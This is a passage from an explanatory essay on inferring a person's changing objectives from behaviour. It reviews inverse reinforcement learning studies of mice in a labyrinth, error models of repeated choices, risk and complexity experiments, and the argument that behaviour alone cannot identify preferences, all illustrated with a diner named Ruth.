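| Active at the salad bowl | Active at the dessert counter | Joint probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Health | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108 | 53% |
| Pleasure | Pleasure | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 31% |
| Health | Pleasure | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.028 | 14% |
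| Pleasure | Health | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 1% |

The chance that she switched objectives at all is only about 15%. Her walk to the desserts mostly makes it less likely that she was pursuing health at the salad bowl, lowering that probability from 0.8 to 0.67. Most methods make this correction by going through the log of actions twice, once forwards and once backwards.

Some actions give no information about which objective is active. If both objectives had made the walk to the dessert counter equally likely, the figure would have stayed at 0.74. Similarly, when a mouse runs down a corridor that leads to both water and home, its movement doesn't show which one it is heading for until the corridor divides. The exact moment of a switch can therefore remain uncertain however good the method is.

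In step 3, a single action can count partly towards each objective. Suppose Ruth passed the same counter three times and took salad, salad and fries, and the probabilities that health was active were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The modeller credits health with 1.6 salads and 0.4 fries, or 80% salad, so salad is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.4 more than fries under that objective. The remaining 0.4 salads and 0.6 fries count towards pleasure, under which fries are worth about 0.4 more than salad. The modeller then subtracts the value of what follows each action to find its immediate reward.

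The loop can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess, so researchers usually run it several times. It also returns reward functions without names, so researchers label each one "water" or "home" based on where it places its rewards.

### Rules for when the objective may change

Every method needs an assumption about switching. An early method, by Monica Babes and colleagues (2011), assumed that each trajectory (one continuous record, such as a day of Ruth's actions) had a single objective, and it grouped trajectories by objective. It could separate the days Ruth chose salad from the days she chose fries, but it could not represent the Tuesday when she ordered a salad in the morning and cancelled it at noon.

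Other early methods allowed the objective to change within a trajectory, and some estimated the number of objectives instead of requiring the analyst to specify it. According to Zhu and colleagues, these methods tended to infer redundant objectives and rapid switching between them.

Much of the later work uses an experiment by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), who let ten thirsty mice roam a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, and a port at one of its dead ends supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled a mouse's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", which each assign a reward to every place in the labyrinth. They let the weights drift gradually, reasoning that thirst and tiredness change slowly compared with the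 time a mouse takes to make one decision.

They selected 200 short, similar trajectories and found two goal maps, one rewarding the water port and the other rewarding home. Water mattered more at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. This models mixed motives more than switching, because a mouse can be drawn to water and home at once.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the drift with jumps between reward functions. Exactly one function is active at a time, and the chance of moving to another depends only on which one is active now. If the health objective persists with probability 0.9 at each step, it lasts ten steps on average, but the chance that it ends at the next step is 10% whether it has lasted one step or fifty. This describes thirst poorly, because thirst builds up the longer a mouse goes without water.

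Zhu and colleagues concluded that objectives change in steps rather than along a smooth curve, because their method predicted behaviour better than a method based on drift, in the labyrinth and in a simulation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because they had programmed the simulated agent to change its goal in jumps. Their method also predicted the simulated behaviour better when both methods had only one reward function and nothing could change. They attributed this to solving for the rewards more exactly, so part of the advantage did not come from modelling jumps. The dispute continues, and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) returned to rewards whose weights vary over time, testing them on mice in a maze and mice moving freely.

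### Switching that depends on place and history

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, kept the jumps between goals but added two kinds of memory. In their method, SWIRL, the chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, so a mouse that has just reached the water port can become more likely to change its goal. The reward can also depend on where the mouse was a moment earlier.

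They first tested SWIRL on a simulated agent in a small grid, using two reward functions they had written themselves. Every switching model predicted the agent's later actions better than a model with a single reward function, but only the full version of SWIRL, with both kinds of memory, accurately recovered the true rewards. It still performed fairly well when they scrambled up to 30% of the training data, which is encouraging for using it on noisy human data.

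For the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues cut the ten mice's movements into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They found three objectives, which they called water, home and explore. One of the reward functions picked out the water port, which is a real success because they had not given the method its location.

Memory lets the exploring objective value the port differently depending on where the mouse has just been. On a scale from 0 to 1, it assigned 0.7 to reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 to staying there and 1.0 to leaving. These values make sense if the port has just run dry for 90 seconds. Versions of SWIRL without both kinds of memory produced many rapid switches between objectives, as well as "water" periods in which the mouse never visited the port. Most of these disappeared in the full version. Some apparent changes of objective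 may therefore come from leaving something out of the model, such as where the mouse has just been.

However, a longer memory requires much more computation. If rewards depend on the last two locations, the method has to handle up to 127², or 16,129, combinations, and with four locations the maximum is about 260 million. Versions with a memory of three or four locations predicted the mice's behaviour better still, but Ke and colleagues used two for their main results because the longer memories produced nearly the same objectives.

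### PRISM's three experiments

The newest of these methods, PRISM (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*), is meant to avoid fixing the length of the memory in advance. It uses a recurrent neural network, a small network that updates a running summary of the trajectory at every step, and estimates from that summary how likely each objective is. It then adjusts the estimate according to how well each objective explains the action, just as the figure of 0.74 for Ruth became 0.55. There is no backward pass, which makes the calculation faster but means that the next action does not revise the estimate for the previous one.

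The first experiment used a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent tries to reach one corner but sometimes gives up and heads for the opposite one. A hidden counter records its frustration, which a memoryless model can't represent. The chance of giving up is 15% after one collision with a barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. A change of goal resets the counter.

PRISM predicted the agent's behaviour best, and its estimate of the active goal followed the hidden counter. The researchers also compared each method's estimates with the true value of each position, and here PRISM was not the most accurate for both goals. For the goal of giving up, its average error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the earlier method by Zhu and colleagues and 6.74 for a single reward function. But for the original goal, the single reward function had the smallest error, 2.06 compared with 2.40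 for PRISM.

The second experiment used the labyrinth data, with the same ten mice, 127 nodes and 238 trajectories. PRISM found the same three objectives as SWIRL. Its log-likelihood on trajectories not used to fit it was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. A log-likelihood here is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, so values closer to zero are better. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM typically assigned the mouse's next move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%.

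Even this modest lead may come from an unfair comparison. SWIRL scores each action using only the mouse's current location and what happened before. In PRISM's labyrinth experiment, the switching network receives the current location and also the current action. If the score uses the network's output for that same step, the network's input already includes the action being predicted. In the example of Ruth, the model gives her walk to the dessert counter a probability of 0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40. If the model received the walk as input and lowered the probability of health to 0.55 before scoring it, the walk's probability would rise to 0.48 with no improvement in prediction. Sheng and colleagues also compared PRISM only with the version of SWIRL that has a memory of two locations, although the versions with longer memories predict better.

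The third experiment used a large collection of recordings of people moving objects with remote-controlled robot arms. Sheng and colleagues grouped the video frames into 2,048 situations and the movements into 32 actions. With four reward functions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The boundaries between these stages were consistent across objects and settings, even though nobody had labelled the stages.

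### Choosing the number of objectives

In both SWIRL and PRISM, the analyst sets the number of reward functions before the loop begins. A natural way to choose the number is to try several and keep the one whose model best predicts new data, because a model with too many objectives should fit chance patterns in its training data and predict new trajectories less well. But PRISM's predictions kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added objectives.

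| Number of reward functions | Log-likelihood, labyrinth | Log-likelihood, robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

They chose three objectives for the labyrinth because they saw the gains levelling off from four, because the mice had two obvious destinations, and to allow a comparison with SWIRL. But a fourth objective still improved the score by 0.06, three quarters the size of PRISM's 0.08 lead over SWIRL. For the robot arms, they stopped at four because further objectives captured brief gripper adjustments that they could not interpret.

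Ke and colleagues chose the number of objectives in much the same way. They tried between two and five on the labyrinth, and the fit of their main version levelled off only beyond four. But the fourth objective mainly split exploring into two similar kinds, so they presented three for simplicity. Ashwood and colleagues had reported two for the same mice, and when they allowed a third, it repeated the water map. Because Ashwood and colleagues selected short, similar trajectories, they may have left out much of the wandering that the later papers call exploring, so the three results do not flatly contradict each other.

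The analyst also influences how often the objective seems to change. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues penalised PRISM for rapid switching and showed how varying the penalties changes the division of a trajectory. The choice of network matters too. When they replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the design behind most large language models, a model with three objectives predicted the mice's behaviour no better than a model with one.

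Zhu and colleagues defend setting the number of objectives by hand because it lets researchers choose how finely to describe behaviour. That is reasonable for summarising what mice do. It is more worrying when an assistant has to serve Ruth's objectives, because an analyst who splits pleasure into "salty" and "sweet" might give pleasure two votes against one for health.

### Goals, habits and stages of a plan

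Testing on new trajectories guards against overfitting, but it can't show that the patterns in the behaviour are goals. A switching model with memory is very flexible, and it will predict better than a simpler model whenever actions depend on the past in a way the simpler model ignores. Similarly, two orderings fitted all the wine drinker's choices, although she had neither.

Ke and colleagues tried to separate goals from habits with a second set of mice, which wandered around an empty arena. They compared SWIRL with a model that also switches between hidden modes but treats each mode as a habit, a table of what the mouse tends to do next. SWIRL predicted the mice's behaviour better. But in this experiment, its reward functions can reproduce any such table exactly. Under Boltzmann choice, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability produces the same behaviour as the habit.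 SWIRL's better score therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted the two models, rather than behaviour that only a goal could explain.

Brain measurements offer more independent evidence. The researchers who recorded these mice also tracked dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, in one brain region. Ke and colleagues compared dopamine levels with the rewards they had inferred for each of five objectives. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so at least two of the inferred functions may reflect something the mouse found rewarding, but one has almost no such support.

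Stages of a single plan can also look like separate objectives. The people steering the robot arms presumably wanted to move an object from one place to another, and approaching, grasping and carrying it were steps towards that goal. One way to tell stages from objectives is to interrupt the plan. If a colleague puts the object in its place while the arm is still reaching for it, an operator with a single plan will stop, but one who wanted to grasp for the sake of grasping will carry on. Recordings of uninterrupted work don't contain this evidence. A log of Ruth walking to the canteen, queueing and paying would divide just as easily into three "objectives", and an assistant would be wrong to ask which of them matters most to her.

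A single objective can partly explain even the mice's behaviour at the water port. A mouse that wanted only water would still leave the port after drinking, because no more water comes out for 90 seconds, and would return later. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer a single reward function that depends on what has already happened. Such a function could reward a visit to the port only if the mouse's last drink was long enough ago.

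But thirst explains only part of what mice do in the labyrinth. Ashwood and colleagues also studied ten mice that had plenty to drink and no water port, and these mice still explored the labyrinth and went home. Exploring and going home are therefore not just stages in a plan to get water. A single reward function that depends on how thirsty, tired or curious the mouse is could still explain both, and the mouse's movements can't rule this out, for the same reason that Ruth's purchases at the counter couldn't.

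Learning could also produce false switches, because a newcomer to a maze takes different turns from an expert even if both want the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer a fixed reward function from the direction in which an agent's behaviour changes as it improves. They assume that the agent learns by a particular algorithm in small steps of known size, which is more realistic for a computer program than for a mouse. Ashwood and colleagues selected trajectories in a way that happened to exclude roughly the first 25 for each mouse. Ke and colleagues assumed that the mice already acted optimally for whatever they wanted, because the mice had learned efficient routes to the water within the first hour.

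### From mice to people

Very little of this work concerns people. The only human behaviour that any of these papers model with several reward functions is in the robot recordings, which capture a few seconds of manual work, not conflicting wishes. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that their method could uncover the changing goals of doctors who allocate donated organs, but they did not try this. Sheng and colleagues mention drivers who alternate between keeping to their lane, overtaking and parking, but only as an illustration. None of the papers recovers several objectives from one person's meals, purchases or viewing.

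The most recent paper, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also studies mice. Its method allows objectives either to switch or to change gradually. It found a small set of objectives that mice switched between while catching crickets, and rewards that changed gradually as other mice learned a labyrinth. The models also generated long stretches of behaviour that resembled the real animals'. This is a harder test than predicting the next step, because a model can do well at that just by predicting that the animal will continue what it is doing.

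Ruth's objectives are harder to recover than a mouse's. A researcher knows where each turn in a maze leads, but an assistant doesn't know how Ruth expects the fries to affect her afternoon. There is also less data. The labyrinth data contain 119,000 steps, and Ashwood and colleagues say that even their simpler method needs over a hundred trajectories, while Ruth's hundred lunches provide only a hundred separate choices. Researchers could pool her record with other people's, as they pooled the ten mice, but a difference between two people could then be mistaken for one person switching objectives.

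These methods also leave out people's ability to anticipate changes in their own objectives, an ability mice may lack. When they calculate the value of an action under one objective, they assume that this objective will stay active forever. The person in the model can switch but never expects to, like Miller and Yampolskiy's man who always expects to clean his room tomorrow. If Ruth pays the canteen to take fries off Tuesday's menu, the model cannot explain this as protection against her own hunger, because while she is planning she expects to choose the salad anyway. The payment would have to be explained some other way, such as by a preference for short menus.

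## Telling switching apart from noise and limited thinking

The methods developed for mice assume that an animal pursues its active objective well, apart from random slips. If its behaviour varies for any other reason, the fitted model may include an objective the animal doesn't have. The same mistake is possible with Ruth. She could have only one utility function and still take fries on 30 days out of 100 because she pressed the wrong button, took the first acceptable dish on the list, or couldn't decide and chose at random.

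### One utility function, imperfectly followed

Random error is the simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent choices. A person may misread a question, misremember the options, add up their features wrongly or press the wrong key. If such errors occur at a constant rate, Ruth is as likely to contradict herself after five minutes as after a week. Errors on different questions should also be unrelated. If hunger switches her objective, it should push her towards fries, cake and crisps on the same day, whereas random errors would push some choices towards these foods and others away from them.

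People may also think less than a perfect maximiser would. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely compare every option, and often take the first one that is good enough. Economists call this kind of limited thinking bounded rationality. Suppose salad is worth 9 to Ruth, fries 7 and soup 4, and she accepts anything worth at least 6. If the menu lists soup, then fries, then salad, she takes the fries. If it lists the salad before the fries, she takes the salad. A modeller who hadn't recorded the order of the menu might give her two preference orderings. The modeller could test for this by shuffling the menu while keeping her hunger and the hour the same, because a switch triggered by hunger would not follow the order of the dishes.

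Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a version of this idea called resource rationality, in which a person uses the best way of thinking available to her, taking into account the time and effort it requires. Suppose Ruth's quick guess is wrong 30% of the time, she loses 0.5 units of utility with each wrong lunch, and thinking it through takes time and effort equivalent to 1 unit. For a single lunch, thinking would prevent an average loss of only 0.15 units, so she should guess. If the same decision fixes her next 200 lunches, thinking would prevent an average loss of 30 units, so she should think it through. This theory therefore predicts that her reversals will become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas conflicting objectives would still conflict at higher stakes.

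These tests can fail if the trigger also affects how much Ruth thinks. When she is hungry, she may stop reading the menu sooner. Her choices would then vary with hunger, as a switching model predicts, even though she would still prefer the salad if she read far enough to see it.

Finally, some people may want their choice to be random. The economist Mark Machina modelled such a preference in 1985. Someone who can't decide between two options may prefer a coin toss to either, perhaps because it spares her the responsibility of choosing. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested for this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They told participants that they would face the same question several times in a row, and a large majority still gave different answers to some of the questions. Neither forgetfulness nor a trigger that changes over hours can explain that. A modeller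 can also offer Ruth a coin toss. If she has two objectives and acts on one at a time, she should turn it down, because she will prefer one of the options under whichever objective is active.

### Asking the same question twice

According to Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), answers vary because people differ from each other, change their minds, and make random errors. Only the last two can explain variation in a single person's answers, and Birnbaum separates them by repeating each question on two time scales.

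Suppose Ruth fills in a long questionnaire about food in several sessions, days apart. In each session she says twice whether she prefers salad or fries, with the buttons swapped and dozens of other questions in between. Birnbaum assumes that her true preference stays the same within a session, so if her two answers differ, one must be an error. Answers from different sessions may also differ because her preference has changed.

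If her error rate is e, her two answers within a session disagree when she makes exactly one error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If e is 0.1, that probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

Now suppose that her answers to the same question in different sessions disagree 30% of the time. Subtracting 18 from 30 would suggest that her preference changed in 12% of cases, but this is too low, because errors can hide a change as well as imitate one. When her preference has changed, her answers disagree unless she makes exactly one error, so they disagree 82% of the time. If c is the probability that her preference differs between the two sessions, then

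0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c = 0.30,

so c = 0.12 / 0.64, or about 19%.

The method can distinguish people whose overall choices look identical. In an example adapted from Birnbaum to fit Ruth's lunches, two people each choose fries 60% of the time.

| Answers within a session | Person 1, out of 100 sessions | Person 2, out of 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Salad both times | 30 | 16 |
| Salad, then fries | 10 | 24 |
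| Fries, then salad | 10 | 24 |
| Fries both times | 50 | 36 |

Person 2's answers fit a single, permanent preference for fries with an error rate of 40%. Person 1 contradicts herself much less often within a session. Her answers fit an error rate of 11% and a preference that favours fries in 63% of sessions and salad in the rest. A modeller who knew only that each person chose fries 60% of the time could not tell them apart.

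The data can also contradict the model, which requires "salad, then fries" to be as common as "fries, then salad" because an error is equally likely on either showing. If one order is clearly more common, something is changing during the session. The disagreement rate within a session also can't exceed 50% in the long run, whatever the error rate. Someone who likes to hedge might exceed this limit by answering salad once and fries once in nearly every session. If she instead picks each answer at random, the method will count her randomising as error.

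Some people in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiments went from one ordering to its exact opposite, which suggests that their preferences changed. But the method assumes that errors are independent, and some mistakes persist. A person who misunderstood the instructions for a whole session, or who used a crude shortcut one day and a careful comparison the next, would also appear to have changed her preference. The method can therefore show that something lasting changed, but not that it was her objective.

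### When preferences move during a session

The calculation assumes that Ruth's preference stays the same within a session. If she fills in the questionnaire between eleven and noon, she will get hungrier, and the method will count some of her switches as errors. The same 18% disagreement rate could come from an error rate of only 5% and a preference that changes between the two showings about 10% of the time. Her preference would then differ between sessions 25% of the time, rather than 19%.

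Her memory would distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose she recognises half of the repeated questions and copies her earlier answers. Her disagreements within a session then fall from 18% to 9%, so the modeller believes she makes few errors and concludes that her preference changed in 26% of cases. Short sessions reduce the first problem but make her more likely to remember her answers, so the questionnaire needs many other questions between the repeats.

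One question is not enough either, because after 20 sessions chance would typically move the measured rate of disagreement within a session by about 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 12-point gap that the modeller wants to interpret. Repeating many different questions helps, provided that their errors are independent. Neither Tversky nor Regenwetter and colleagues, whose tests of random preferences Birnbaum criticised, repeated questions within a block in this way. A canteen log doesn't contain such repeats either, because people don't order the same lunch twice within ten minutes, so an assistant would have to ask Ruth some extra questions.

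### Choosing who gets a kidney

In the largest recent experiment with a suitable design, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years gained from the transplant, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

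Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and each contained 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time so that participants would not recognise them.

The researchers varied the difficulty of these six comparisons. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of the hard comparisons, one patient had waited nine years and had no convictions. The other had two convictions for violent crimes, but had four children and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

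Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often on the harder ones. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a comparison that matched that person's most common answer. Stability was lower among people who considered more features and, to a modest extent, among people who took longer to answer.

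They argue that these associations show that instability is more than random noise. The link between instability and difficulty is weak evidence for this, because ordinary error models also predict it. Under Boltzmann choice, a person with one fixed utility function makes more errors when she values two patients almost equally. Switching predicts the same pattern, because two slightly different ways of weighing the features usually agree on easy cases and disagree only on close ones.

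The repeats within each session could have helped tell switching apart from noise, but Keswani and colleagues combined them with the repeats across sessions in a single measure. A person with a permanent preference and an error rate between 6% and 20% would produce much the same figures. The published version of the paper links to the public data, so another researcher could apply Birnbaum's calculation to them.

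Their other evidence is more directly about change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement was slightly lower for sessions further apart (correlation −0.12). A fixed preference with a constant error rate would not produce this decline, but the effect is small and was measured over about a week.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the fitted models.

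| Answers | Fitted models | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but started out using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each one counted |

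The people in the first two rows may have been getting tired and falling back on one feature, or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, and that choices alone don't show which one occurred. Asking people what mattered to them doesn't easily settle it either. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the most stable answers gave descriptions that matched their choices least well, naming many features when they had used few.

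Noise alone could put people in the last row, even though they look like the best candidates for switching. A model with eight weights, fitted to 60 error-prone answers, will come out differently each time even if the person's objective never changes. People who make many errors will therefore tend to have both unstable answers and unstable models, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.65. The researchers also report that this group's shifts in weight grew strongly over the sessions, but they measured this by adding up squared changes from one session to the next, and such a total cannot fall.

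Prediction gives more convincing evidence of change. When the researchers trained a model on one session's answers from people in the last row, its predictions got worse the further ahead it had to predict. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Constant noise would make the model inaccurate, but its accuracy wouldn't keep falling. Growing tiredness could still explain the trend if people made more errors in later sessions. If so, their two answers within a session should disagree more often as the study goes on, whereas a change of objective between sessions need not have this effect.

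### Attitudes to risk in tasks without risk

Complicated questions can also produce errors that all go in the same direction. Ryan Oprea tested this with imaginary boxes of money in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). In one task, 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. The lottery version pays whatever is in one box picked at random. The other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, pays a hundredth of the total in all 100 boxes, which is exactly $2.50 with no risk.

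People usually value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average payout of $22.50. They seem to seek risk when a win is unlikely and avoid it when a win is likely, and the pattern reverses for losses. This pattern helped to inspire several theories of preference, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. Someone looking for switching could even treat the odds as a trigger that changes a person's attitude to risk.

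Oprea's participants made the same errors with the mirrors as with the lotteries. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors, and an apparent dislike of losses was 80% as strong. People who misjudged the mirrors more also deviated more with the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 when Oprea counted errors by their direction. Changing how Oprea asked for a value had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake people make when something is hard to value.

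The experiment drew strong criticism. Uri Simonsohn reported a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the typical person valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with the lotteries. Across Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

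Simonsohn also explains how confusion can look like an attitude to risk. Suppose 80% of people value the boxes correctly, and 20% answer at random between $0 and $25, for an average of $12.50. The average answer for 10 full boxes is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, which is above the correct $2.50. For 90 full boxes it is $20.50, which is below the correct $22.50. The group appears to like long odds and dislike short ones, although nobody has any attitude to risk. The median answers would still be correct.

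In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made far fewer errors as they worked through them. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated in the usual direction, as did about three quarters of the individual valuation errors, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors were still correlated.

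This does not rule out random answers. In the example, 90% of them would overvalue the 10 full boxes, so random errors would also go mostly in the usual direction. People who answer at random in one task may well do so in the other, which would also produce a correlation. A second critique, Sohn (2025), *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 full boxes below 10 full boxes, and that most of the anomalies came from these participants. That share is so much higher than Simonsohn's 21% that the two figures must measure different things, but both suggest that many people did not understand the task.

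Choices between two options would be a fairer test, because random answers then push the results towards an even split instead of towards the usual pattern. Experiments of this kind have given conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between lotteries in nearly the same way as between mirrors. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people took more risks at long odds than at short odds, but showed no such difference with the corresponding mirrors.

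So Oprea has not shown that most attitudes to risk are mistakes, and in a reply to the blog he denies proposing that complexity should replace prospect theory. But he and Simonsohn agree that measurement error can look like a preference in some experiments. Whether the cause is complexity or confusion matters less to a modeller, because in both cases a utility function fitted to the answers would describe something the person does not want.

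### Impatience without any delay

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea applied the same idea to time in *Complexity and Time*. They asked people to value immediate payments that shrank by a fixed proportion several times over, as a discounted payment does. Impatience shouldn't affect these valuations, yet they showed the patterns that economists usually interpret as impatience and present bias. People who made larger errors in these tasks also discounted real delays more strangely. Simonsohn's objection could apply here too, because a person who doesn't follow the instructions, or who mistakes the immediate payment for a delayed one, would produce similar results.

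If they are right, some of the present bias that economists have measured with questions about money is really difficulty with arithmetic. The evidence from snacks and dull work is less exposed to this problem. Read and van Leeuwen's participants chose from the same snacks twice, a week ahead and on the day, and the second choice was no harder than the first. Complexity alone doesn't explain why most of those who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, while hardly anyone changed in the other direction.

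A modeller could test Ruth with a mirror by asking her, before and after lunch, questions that demand similar effort but have a correct answer, such as which of two complicated meal vouchers is worth more. If she does equally well both times but still prefers fries only when hungry, poor thinking probably doesn't explain the change. If hunger also makes her worse at comparing vouchers, at least part of her apparent second objective may be a failure to work out what she wants.

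### A stable ordering that competes with salience

A recent economic model combines a fixed objective with careless choice. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, draw on the distinction in psychology between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. With probability α, the person deliberates and takes the best option according to one stable ordering. Otherwise she chooses automatically, and the chance that she takes an option is proportional to a weight w, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is. The probability that she chooses x from a menu S is

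P(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over S) + α if x is the best option in S,

and the final α drops out if x is not the best.

Raw frequencies can be misleading. In one of their numerical examples, Ruth deliberates 20% of the time and thinks salad is the best of four dishes, but salad has an automatic weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 each for fries, pizza and a burger.

| Menu | Salad | Each other dish |
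|---|---|---|
| Salad and one other dish | 40% | 60% |
| Salad and two others | 31% | 34% |
| Salad and all three others | 28% | 24% |

She chooses salad less often than anything else on every menu of two or three dishes, so an assistant that relied on frequencies would rank it last. But she chooses it most often on the full menu, because when she deliberates she picks salad however long the menu is, while each added dish reduces how often she picks the others automatically.

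The modeller can also use this to find the stable ordering. In the example, the ratio of salad choices to fries choices rises from 0.67 to 0.92 to 1.17 as the menu grows. If all her choices were automatic, it would stay at one third. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if the model is correct, choices from menus of two and three options are enough to determine α, the weights and the whole ordering. They also fitted the model to an earlier experiment on choices over time, and it did better than several standard statistical models of choice. The basic version can't produce the attraction effect, but an extension in which some options are randomly unavailable can.

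The model makes different predictions from switching triggered by hunger. If each of Ruth's choices is independently drawn as deliberate or automatic, she should contradict herself as often within a session as between sessions. More time to think should also raise α, so she should choose salad more often. If hunger instead makes her really want fries, she should still want them after ten minutes' thought.

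Without such tests, we can't tell from the choice frequencies whether only one of the orderings is Ruth's. A random utility model produces automatic choices of this form when a certain kind of random noise shifts the value of each option, so the basic dual-system model is a special case of the random utility model. Ruth's lunches could equally well come from one real ordering and frequent distraction, or from switching among many orderings, one of which comes up more often than the rest.

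Masatlioglu and Vu suggest other interpretations of their formula. In one, the person has two selves, one of which likes to randomise. In another, somebody recommends a ranking, which the person follows with probability α. For example, Ruth might follow a dietitian's list one day in five and choose what she likes on the other four. An assistant that inferred the stable ordering from her lunches and acted on it would then be serving the dietitian's ranking instead of Ruth's own preferences.

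## Why behaviour alone cannot identify the objective

A modeller who could predict every lunch Ruth will ever order might still not know whether the stable preferences behind those choices were hers or her dietitian's. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues more generally that knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine what she wants, even if we choose the simplest explanation of her behaviour.

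### Two unknowns behind every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns R into behaviour. (It has nothing to do with the far-sighted "planner" in Shefrin and Thaler's model.) The result is her policy π, a full list of what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The modeller sees only π and has to infer both p and R, which is like recovering two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and the modeller can infer almost nothing about one without some information about the other.

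Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This can be proved in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. For example, Ruth might care only about how many napkins the canteen uses, and her planner might have her order salads ahead and fries at noon whatever she cared about. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts her lunches perfectly. Observing more lunches can't refute it, because the theorem already assumes that the modeller knows her behaviour perfectly.

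Even when the person plans well, inverse reinforcement learning leaves a milder ambiguity, such as how Ruth's rewards are split between noon and the afternoon. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this result in general form. The competing reward functions all lead to the same choices, so an assistant in the same canteen could use any of them. Watching her in sufficiently different environments can also narrow the possibilities. Neither remedy works when the planner is unknown, because the competing reward functions may then lead to opposite lunches.

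Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the reward that a course of action loses compared with the best one available. They use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, salad might be worth 1 and fries −1, or the other way round, with soup worth 0 in both cases. Choosing soup then gives a regret of 1 in either case, while choosing salad or fries risks the largest possible regret, 2.

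| The assistant orders | Regret if Ruth wants salad | Regret if Ruth wants fries |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 | 2 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 |
| Fries | 2 | 0 |

In every row the two regrets add up to 2, the gap between the best and worst lunch, so at least one must be 1 or more. The same reasoning applies to any reward function and its reverse. An assistant that orders salad may do perfectly well, but Ruth's behaviour alone can't rule out the larger regret.

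### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

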